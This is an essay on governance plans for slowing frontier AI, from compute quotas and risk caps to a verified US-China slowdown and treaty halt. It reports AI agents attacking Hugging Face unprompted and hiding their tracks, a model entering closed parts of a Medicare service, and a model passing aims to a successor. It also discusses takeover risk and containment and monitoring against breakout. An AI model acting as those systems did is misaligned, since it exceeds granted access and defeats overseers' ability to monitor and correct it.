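Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, since most projects mix the two and the company knows far more about them. AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the share of compute reserved for safety research, with approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every rival. But companies might keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the research less relevant to their real models. AI Futures Project suggests starting the share at around 5% and raising it once the rules work. Auditors with the same access as employees would check the figures. Companies would also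 have to stop training on customers' data and stop buying AI-generated data, because otherwise a friendly customer could do part of their research for them.

Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. When progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule would have little effect. If AI were speeding up research tenfold, nine months would bring as much progress as seven and a half years at the human pace, and the rule would be much more restrictive. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming could therefore accept the rule without expecting to lose much. The public would also get each model before that model could help design its successor, the reverse of what happens in *AI 2027*. The rule depends on auditors being able to judge when a model is helping with AI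 research, which its proponents think is feasible after some trial and error.

In principle the writers prefer a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period ends in catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. In their example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from automating all coding to beating top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of AI takeover along the way. They think a limit could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, and that with three frontier companies it would work out at roughly 1% per company per month:

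1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

However, an effective limit would make the period longer than 18 months. Over 30 months, the same 1% would add up to about 60%, so the monthly figure would have to fall as development slowed. Even 1% is very high by the standards of other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

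A risk limit would reward a company for anything that made it safer, such as using a less efficient training method or withdrawing a model caught trying to pass its own aims to its successor. Fixed shares of compute don't do this, and most of the extra time they provide comes early, when AI systems are weaker and less useful for safety research. But a risk limit depends on estimates of risk, and nobody has a reliable method for making them. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares apply equally to every company and leave less room for judgement, which makes corruption easier to detect.

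All five writers would start aggressive pacing by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their team's median dates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start now, but all favour trials.

### Whether China would overtake

The usual objection is that American rules would let China take the lead in AI. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) made this argument even about the much milder limits on releases that the US government imposed in June. AI Futures Project replies that slowing the United States also slows China. Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. They also use algorithms that American researchers discovered, and spies can steal whatever American companies fail to protect.

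The writers estimate that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. This implies that Chinese companies would progress at a third to two thirds of their present speed without more advanced American models to follow. If China came close, the United States could speed up again. It might even end up with a larger lead, because American companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, and a year spent on security would make the next generation harder to steal.

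*America First*, an essay on whether the United States could control the pace of AI development alone, points out that the case for coordinating with China rests on the risk that China might otherwise overtake the United States. There is less reason to fear this if Chinese progress consists mainly of copying, but nobody has tested how well Chinese companies would do without American models to copy. DeepSeek quickly matched an early OpenAI reasoning model, which fits both the view that Chinese companies depend on copying and the view that they don't, since DeepSeek had an American example to follow but apparently didn't need to steal the model.

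Even by the writers' estimate, domestic rules gain about a year at most. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations cites Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced developers in several countries to agree. American politics could also end the slowdown well before China caught up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A government that slowed the industry would therefore risk many voters' savings.

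### Company leaders ask for limits

In September 2026, leaders of two frontier companies publicly called for restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) proposed turning the companies' voluntary safety policies into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it built a more capable system. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce this. Until such rules exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

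The same essay shows why a company finds it hard to slow down alone. Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI, for example by securing critical computer systems. OpenAI also continues to build an automated AI researcher, because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. But he doesn't think greatly accelerating AI research would be the right collective choice.

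Six days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar call for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In January he had considered a slowdown essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026) attributes his change of mind to the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, and to an attack that summer on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out the attack without anyone telling them to, and hid their tracks. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take control of the entire internet.

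Amodei set out a three-part plan, and *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step on its own. Puel considered this the first unilateral commitment of its kind by a frontier company, but a modest one. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported Amodei's essay. Amodei had already argued in June that the transparency laws he once preferred were no longer enough, and that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as the FAA requires of aircraft.

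David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agreed with Amodei about the danger of a race but not about who should restrain it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's comparison of METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. He argued that bank supervisors get results because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR can't do. Karpf also noted that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation, which went ahead in November.

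Karpf is right that monitoring without penalties depends on the company's goodwill. But a company can also want binding rules out of self-interest, because it would lose customers and staff to rivals if it slowed down alone but keep much the same position if everyone had to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI executives and researchers as caught in a race that they can't safely slow by themselves. AI Futures Project suggests that risk assessments trusted by every company could let them slow down step by step, each responding to the others, although a single defector could restart the race.

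### What the US government did in 2026

By then the government had begun to intervene, mainly in the release of finished models. On June 2, two months after Anthropic revealed the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and assigned the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. This part of the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

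Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic had released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, called the action a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic complied by suspending both models for all users for several weeks. A public service can't easily check every user's nationality, which may explain why Americans lost access too.

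On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. On July 8, the administration reportedly approved a broad launch. Later that month, the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access* reported that officials had begun deciding which organisations got early access to new models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied in the story that the government approves releases.

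In August, an official told reporters that the voluntary framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it was still unpublished in mid-October. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted that the public didn't know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether companies could still share their models with other governments.

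These measures show that the US government can take a frontier model off the market within days. They don't pace the frontier in AI Futures Project's sense, because the order doesn't stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one. The order's test measures hacking ability, so a model could pass and still be a capable AI researcher or a schemer. The review doesn't cover open-weight models, according to the Japanese technology site Cloud Watch (2026), although nobody can withdraw such models after release.

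### Secret rules and political abuse

Just Security, a legal forum, argued that the administration could not lawfully have used the June order to create a mandatory permit scheme, which would have required authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress. Export controls gave officials another way to keep a model off the market. After Anthropic lost access to its customers for weeks, OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing a government request could have consequences.

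Critics on both sides of American politics called the result a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached this conclusion on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said that officials had dismissed the risks and so failed to hire the experts they now needed. In remarks reported by PYMNTS, he described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called it a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without stating the rules.

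Adam Conner, who wrote both the Lawfare article and the one for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to the secrecy and to the president's sole control. Under unpublished rules, the administration could give the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the Democrats. It could hold back one company's model while approving that of a competitor, perhaps a company in which the president's family had invested. It could also demand political changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. These cases are hypothetical. But the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", so outsiders could not easily tell whether the June controls were a safety measure or a punishment.

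Conner wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this. A law would also need an agency able to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would make developers submit models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If CAISI lacked enough staff and equipment, the mandatory test would only briefly delay release.

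The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, so the hearings that Conner called for have become more likely. Congress can demand to see the unpublished framework much sooner than it can replace it with legislation, because President Trump could veto a bill that limited his discretion, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### A national project

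A government can also take over frontier development. It could bring the companies' researchers and compute into one organisation, guard it like a weapons laboratory and decide what it trains. The United States might do part of this under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing private industry. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the government uses the act to pool compute. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025).

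Security is the best argument for such a project. The same paper cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes American frontier research as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. It considers precautions covering the hardware supply chain, staff, and the electronic signals that equipment gives off. A company that paid for all of them would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't, whereas a national project would have no domestic competitor.

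Ending domestic competition would also lengthen the lead immediately. Suppose the top American company is one month ahead of another American company and six months ahead of China. If the two American companies merge, their usable lead grows from one month to six because their nearest rival is now Chinese. With much better security, the lead might approach the year that AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up after an American halt. A year is still only the low end of the one to three years that Greenblatt assumes for his Plan B. Rules binding every American company would produce much of the same gain without a merger, so security is the main reason to go further.

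Whether a project makes AI safer depends on how the government uses the time. A government that nationalises AI to beat China will find it hard to pause once it is ahead. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who supported the July letter, compared the present race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to remarks reproduced by Axios. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered and tested a bomb two months later.

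China would also have to guess whether the managers of a secret American military project to build superintelligence planned to pause. If it believed that the first to succeed would dominate, it would have a reason to speed up or attack. This is largely why Barnett and Scher of MIRI rated the risks of both war and loss of control as high for a national project. A national project would also put the strongest AI under one chain of command, creating the danger of a power grab that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described for companies. Outside auditors and independent researchers would have even less access to it than they have to private companies.

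### Holding back rivals by sabotage

A state can threaten to disable its rivals' AI projects instead of trying to outrun them, as in Barnett and Scher's Threat of Sabotage. The best-known version of this idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin by spying on a rival's project and covertly interfering with a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres.

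A major advantage of MAIM is that rivals don't need to trust each other or sign anything. Large data centres are hard to hide and depend on power lines, cooling and complicated software, so an attacker has many ways to disrupt them. A country that expects a rival's superintelligence to leave it defenceless also has an obvious motive to attack. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists MAIM among the competing plans that contain a kernel of truth. If only one side used sabotage, it could also extend that side's lead, which might give a country that was pacing its own companies more than a year.

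But deterrence needs a line that both sides can recognise, and AI development has no obvious one. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but an intelligence explosion could begin inside an existing data centre when a company moves its chips from serving customers to running automated researchers, and the building might look the same from outside. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, but if it acts on suspicion, it may attack an ordinary commercial project. If the chance of such a mistake were 5% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

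The threat also becomes less stable as AI improves. A leader that expects sabotage has reason to bury its data centres, spread training across many sites and use its AI to strengthen its computer defences. Its rival then has a reason to attack now, before an attack becomes harder, and the leader, knowing this, has a reason to hurry. A cyberattack that halts a training run might provoke only a protest, but a missile strike on American or Chinese soil would be an attack on a nuclear power, and neither side can be sure how the other would respond.

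Even successful sabotage mostly delays a rival's AI development, because the rival keeps its researchers and their methods and can replace damaged chips. The rival may also respond by moving development into secret military sites, where fewer people could notice misaligned behaviour. An attacker who covertly corrupts a training run instead of stopping it might leave the rival with a working system whose faults neither side understands.

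Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to reduce these risks by clarifying the steps of escalation in advance, placing data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. A state can move its own data centres unilaterally, but clear limits and inspections need the rival's agreement. This need for agreement brings deterrence close to the international off switch that Barnett and Scher compared it to.

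## The United States and China agree on a verified slowdown

In this scenario, the United States and China slow AI development together, and each can check that the other is keeping to the agreement. If the United States slowed down alone, the slowdown would last only until China caught up, which might take about a year. A shared slowdown could last much longer if neither side can cheat enough to matter.

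The most detailed version is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification, covert projects and economic growth. In its story, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The plan has four principles: buy time for safety research, make AI research fully transparent, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible. Transparency makes it harder for a company to hide a dangerous breakthrough, or for a government to train a secret loyalty into a model. Spreading AI widely keeps a small group from having the best systems to itself. Reversibility lets people turn back if a step goes badly, so they put off any handoff until they have very strong evidence that it is safe.

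### From the deal to the handoff

The story starts much like *AI 2027*. According to thezvi's summary, AI dominates the presidential election of 2028, and in 2029 the winner carries out one of the campaign's bold plans. By then, several scares like the one over Claude Mythos have convinced officials that they are losing control of events, but analysts keep warning that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it. The president therefore proposes joint rules, and China accepts. The limits take full effect in 2030.

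Existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, continue to train and sell models, but they may train them only in monitored data centres and only up to a capability ceiling set by the two governments. From the early 2030s the governments raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, and people everywhere get access to the resulting models. In Scott Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten, other countries join as near-observers. They follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

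In the mid-2030s, the ceiling on AI capabilities stops rising at roughly the level of the top human experts in every field. Vast numbers of AI systems at that level then work on alignment for about five years. A single company with a six-month lead would have about five months for the same work.

The plan doesn't require anyone to trust these systems at first. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model's parameters through them would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the models do and refer suspicious actions to human monitors. Because developers aren't racing, they have no reason to give up reasoning that people can read. They also deliberately build some misaligned models under tight containment to test whether a system of that ability could break out. Alexander accepts that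 none of this would hold a superintelligence, so the plan sets the ceiling on AI ability below that level.

Around 2040, when developers are very sure the AI systems are aligned, governments give them control of what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer and keep the policy layer. A president would still make day-to-day decisions, but an aligned system would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Richard Ngo wanted a slower handoff, and thezvi reports that the plan's writers would prefer one too. The scenario includes an intelligence explosion soon after the handoff mainly for the sake of the story. Alexander thinks that if the systems asked for time until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give it to them.

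### Finding and watching the chips

The plan assumes that each side will cheat if it can, so it relies on controlling chips, which inspectors can count. New chips are easier to control than existing ones because few companies make them. Only a few design AI chips, among them Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few manufacture them, including TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China. The two governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers and would send inspectors to check that they complied.

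Finding the chips that companies have already sold takes more work. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors could trace many of the others through sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The owners would then have to move these chips to licensed sites that the other country's auditors can enter.

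Sales records will be less useful if China makes more of its own chips, because the records will then be Chinese. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) suggests this shift has begun. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for the Nvidia H200, the best chip China may buy under licence, as the country tries to build its own chip industry. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

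Once the chips are at licensed sites, auditors need to confirm that declared work is what its owner claims and that no large undeclared work is running alongside it. Suppose a company declares that it used 40,000 chips for three months to train a model. Auditors can examine the code and data, repeat a sample of the training, and check that all the declared jobs account for the site's capacity. They can then test whether the finished model is below the ceiling. Finding large undeclared data centres requires a separate search, using satellite images and electricity records, for example.

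Alexander estimates that the necessary monitoring technology is one to two years away. The cost looks small. Rodriguez and Cox put it at 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists some of the missing technology, including equipment that would let existing data centres run models but not train them. It also calls for AI auditors that can examine secret material without revealing it, and for reliable lie detectors, though the team sees downsides to lie detectors.

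Even with perfect instruments, someone would have to decide whether a gap in the records was a clerical error or a sign of a hidden project. Officials who had staked their careers on the deal would be tempted to conclude that it was an error.

### What a hidden project could do

One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project built under a hydroelectric dam. The project has computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The 500,000 figure is consistent with the 98.5% estimate if China owns about a sixth of the world's compute, or 33 million H100s, and hides 1.5% of it.

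The branch seems to imply that such a project would reach superintelligence around 2044. One reader asked why the project would need more than ten years to do what racing companies would have done in about one. The writers replied that progress depends heavily on compute and that the project has very little of it.

A rough calculation supports them. In the scenario about half of the world's compute, or 100 million H100s, goes to AI research, which is 200 times what the hidden project has. Suppose that the speed of progress rises with the square root of compute. The number of years, *T*, that the hidden project needs for one year of the open world's progress is then:

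T = √(open research compute ÷ hidden compute)

The table shows how the result changes with the share of China's chips that inspectors miss, if the project starts in 2030.

| Share of China's chips missed | Hidden compute, in H100s | Years needed | Year of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 330,000 | 17 | 2047 |
| 1.5% | 500,000 | 14 | 2044 |
| 3% | 1 million | 10 | 2040 |
| 5% | 1.7 million | 8 | 2038 |

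On these assumptions, the plan has about four years to spare if inspectors miss 1.5% of the chips and none if they miss 3%. The square root is only an illustration, and the hidden project would fall further behind if progress depended more heavily on compute. But the calculation overstates the hidden project's disadvantage by treating all the world's research as one project, when rival companies repeat much of each other's work. The AI Futures Project calls its model a best guess and acknowledges that members of the team had different intuitions about it.

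The hidden project also has to overtake the open ones. If it reached the level of top human experts in 2043, as the branch seems to imply, it would gain little, because everyone else would have had such systems since the mid-2030s. This is one reason the plan raises the ceiling step by step instead of freezing AI at its 2030 level. The danger is greatest during the pause, when the hidden project can keep advancing while the open ones are stopped.

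### Whether published research would let small groups catch up

Controlling chips only works while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had argued a year earlier that progress towards artificial general intelligence depends on researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results. He expected that once they found a better method, the number of groups able to train a superintelligence from scratch would be "in the tens of thousands, spread all around the world".

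One reader used this argument against *AI 2040*, in which giant data centres are regulated and companies must publish their ideas. If Byrnes is right, data centres would be the wrong thing to inspect, and the transparency rules would help the next discovery spread.

Defenders of the plan replied that the two governments would try to get most progress from larger training runs, which they can control, and less from better algorithms. They also argued that companies would have less reason to look for new algorithms if they couldn't keep them secret, and that many improvements would be of little use to a small group. Anyone can copy a new model architecture, but other advances need huge collections of training tasks, or software and chips designed for each other. One defender estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

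The reader was not persuaded, and pointed out that Google had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, though no rule required it to. This is a good example. Researchers also look for better methods because they want recognition, and the first company to use a method can profit even if its rivals read about it the same day.

Regulators would find it hard to steer research in this way. Another reader imagined an Indian company that publishes a training dataset meant to make its model more pleasant to use. India's regulator approves it, but some academics notice that the model also seems slightly smarter, in a way that standard tests don't detect. They tell the American regulator, which is also dealing with complaints about biased European models and persuasive Brazilian ones. A few dozen such cases could add up to a large advance that nobody had approved.

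Full transparency also conflicts with the plan's aim of keeping progress reversible. Governments can lower a ceiling, but if a published technique made existing open-weight models dangerous, nobody could recall the technique or the models. The two governments could reduce this risk by showing sensitive results only to each other's inspectors, but they would lose some of the protection that comes from letting outside scientists look for hidden breakthroughs and secret loyalties.

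Falling costs weaken the plan even if Byrnes is wrong. One reader estimated that chips and algorithms each improve by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At those rates, five years of progress in both would cut the cost of a billion-dollar training run to between $1 million and $10 million, which a university could afford. The pause alone lasts about five years, so the deal needs to slow these trends, as it is supposed to.

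### The threat to destroy compute

If the deal collapsed in the late 2030s, the race that followed could be worse than the one the deal had prevented, because the world would have far more data centres by then. Tom Davidson, who has studied AI-enabled coups, worries about this "dry tinder".

The scenario relies on *mutually assured compute destruction* to deter both sides from breaking the deal. Each side's newest data centres are where the other can attack them. If China expelled the inspectors and began to race, the United States could destroy the chips that China was counting on, and China could do the same if the United States broke the deal. The side that broke the deal would then lose the advantage it had hoped to gain.

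Thezvi describes this arrangement as a version of MAIM, the doctrine under which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. It avoids two of MAIM's weaknesses because each side knows where the other's data centres are, and expelling inspectors is a much clearer signal than a suspicious change in how a company uses its chips.

In the scenario, China builds thousands of data centres in Canada. Kyle Corbitt, a critic quoted by thezvi, couldn't imagine Canadian voters allowing this, especially if Canada was chosen because the sites there would be easy for the United States to attack. Thezvi thought that good enough economic terms would win their approval. Such terms might get the data centres built, but a government would still have to explain to people living nearby why the United States had plans to bomb the sites.

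The threat may also become less believable over time. In 2031 an attack on data centres would mostly interrupt AI research. By 2038, when AI systems in the scenario could do most office work, such an attack could wreck much of the world economy, including the attacker's. A government that expected its rival to hesitate might then risk breaking the deal.

### Whether either government would sign

The writers think China would agree because its leaders, like those in Washington, worry about the speed of change, disruption to society and human survival. China is also behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

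The same tie would end the United States' lead, so an American president would have to fear the race more than losing that lead. On the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader argued that China would do best to sign and then cheat, because the deal would slow American progress and so benefit China even if its hidden project failed. The same discussion includes a more modest description of the plan, in which the United States gives up part of its lead in exchange for several years of alignment research, knowing that China will cheat in small ways and eventually leave. That version is easier to defend because it doesn't require China to be honest, as long as China can't hide enough chips to matter before the research is done.

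American politics may be the harder part. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects and would not connect them by 2028. If voters were angry with AI companies, a candidate could promise to take the companies over, which is a simpler message than a treaty with a rival. The reader added that no government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, as happens in the scenario. This objection identifies a real gap in the scenario, but a national takeover would not rule out a deal, and a government that owned the companies might find it easier to open their data centres to inspectors.

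The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, opposes this kind of deal on principle. It calls a grand bargain leading to a broad détente in AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". It would also reject any exchange of "chips for safety", in which the United States eases its export controls and China promises stronger safety measures. *AI 2040* gives China a say over the chip supply that the United States now uses against it, though it doesn't propose exactly that exchange.

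Ngo objected instead that the plan overemphasized the race with China, and he expected other disruptions to matter more. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that people in Washington already think in terms of a race, and thezvi added that most readers would dismiss a plan that ignored the distrust between the two countries. In thezvi's view, anyone who is sure that one of the governments would never sign should work out an alternative, which is a fair demand but doesn't make either government more likely to sign.

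### The dates and the growth figures

The slowdown in *AI 2040* is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. Rodriguez and Cox report economic growth of about 85% by 2032–33. World output grows roughly 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades. Each American receives a dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for rapidly falling prices. The growth comes from AI workers who are cheaper and faster than people and whose numbers double once or twice a year.

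Growth on this scale would endanger the deal. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would rise by 25% a year, or about ninefold in a decade. In the scenario, the governments therefore limit growth and keep AI-run industry in special zones that all parties can monitor.

Many readers found the figures absurd. Thezvi considers them too optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan would survive much weaker growth. He is right that verification would survive, since it depends on how many chips exist and where they are. Political support would suffer more, because the plan relies on the dividend to keep voters behind the deal and on a share of the new wealth to bring in other countries. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments would have much less to offer.

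Ngo recommended removing the dates because people would fixate on 2040 and miss the details that make the plan valuable. Thezvi replied that critics would then have complained about the missing dates. If AI progress were five years slower than the writers expect, the order of events could stay the same, but inspectors would find their job harder because more chips would be in circulation and each hidden chip could do more.

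### The number of unlikely steps

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thought on first reading that "too many low probability things have to go right". He then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is, and that he didn't know of a better plan. Both reactions make sense, because even the best available plan can still probably fail.

In Rodriguez and Cox, the writers put the chance of a deal at 5–20% and the risk of catastrophe even with a deal at 15%. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the two countries make the deal and avoid catastrophe. Kokotajlo compared going ahead under the plan to "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but considers every alternative worse. He thinks people could probably solve alignment with enough time, but he doesn't expect them to have it. Nate Soares of MIRI would prefer a halt. He doubts the plan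 would work as written but thinks an attempt might produce evidence that changes leaders' minds.

In response to the worry about unlikely steps, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the plan would still help if governments carried it out partly or badly. He thinks verification and very strong transparency would help a lot by themselves. That seems right for verification, since an accurate register of chips would also be useful for a shorter pause or a limit on the largest training runs. Transparency is riskier on its own. If governments made companies publish their research but failed to control the chips, the published research would help everyone in the race go faster.

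### What the two governments did in 2026

Official talks on AI had stalled after a meeting in Geneva in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did agree that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

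The silence ended when President Trump visited China in May 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and that Bessent listed the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

Xi came to Washington in September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late the same night, the White House published a list of outcomes. It included a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which match closely except that the American one calls AI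 "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Neither government explained when it would use the channel. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it and what each side would have to tell the other. In June, for example, an OpenAI model had entered parts of an Australian Medicare reporting service that were closed to the public. It is unclear from the public statements whether the United States would have to warn China if the service had been Chinese.

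Bessent said in remarks released on November 11 that, besides opening the alert channel, the two governments planned to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He did not say when the channel would start. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. They had also not announced a separate date for the November session of the dialogue. The report cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

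The AI commitments the two sides announced that month came from the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, saying that both presidents had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, AsiaOne reported. This covers far more than the nuclear agreement of 2024, but Bessent described no way for either side to check what the other's weapons do.

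The Shenzhen meeting set no limits on what either country may develop. That day, Trump declared his opposition to strong regulation of AI and said, "Frankly, I won't allow that." Xi was more open to joint action and called for the two countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position fits the scenario's claim that China has more to gain from a deal, although a general call for coordination is a much smaller commitment than letting American auditors into Chinese data centres.

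American chip policy is moving away from the plan. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. These controls could still help a later deal, because officials who enforce them have to learn where chips go and who uses them. For now, though, they give Chinese companies a reason to hide their chips.

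Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the two presidents to meet again in Miami in December. The deal in *AI 2040* comes in 2029, under the next US president, so the scenario doesn't depend on Trump and Xi agreeing on limits that soon. But American and Chinese negotiators would have to work unusually fast, getting from an incident channel to inspectors in each other's data centres in about three years. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 and took another nine years to agree on their first limits on nuclear missiles, which are much easier to count than chips.

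## Frontier development is halted by treaty

In this scenario, governments stop the development of more capable general AI systems worldwide and allow it to resume only when they have good evidence that it is safe, which could take decades. People could still use existing AI systems. Unlike the slowdown in *AI 2040*, the halt has no target date for superintelligence.

MIRI is the main advocate of a halt. Its governance team considers it the only acceptable way to deal with misaligned superintelligence and has drafted a treaty to show how it could work.

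### The argument for a halt

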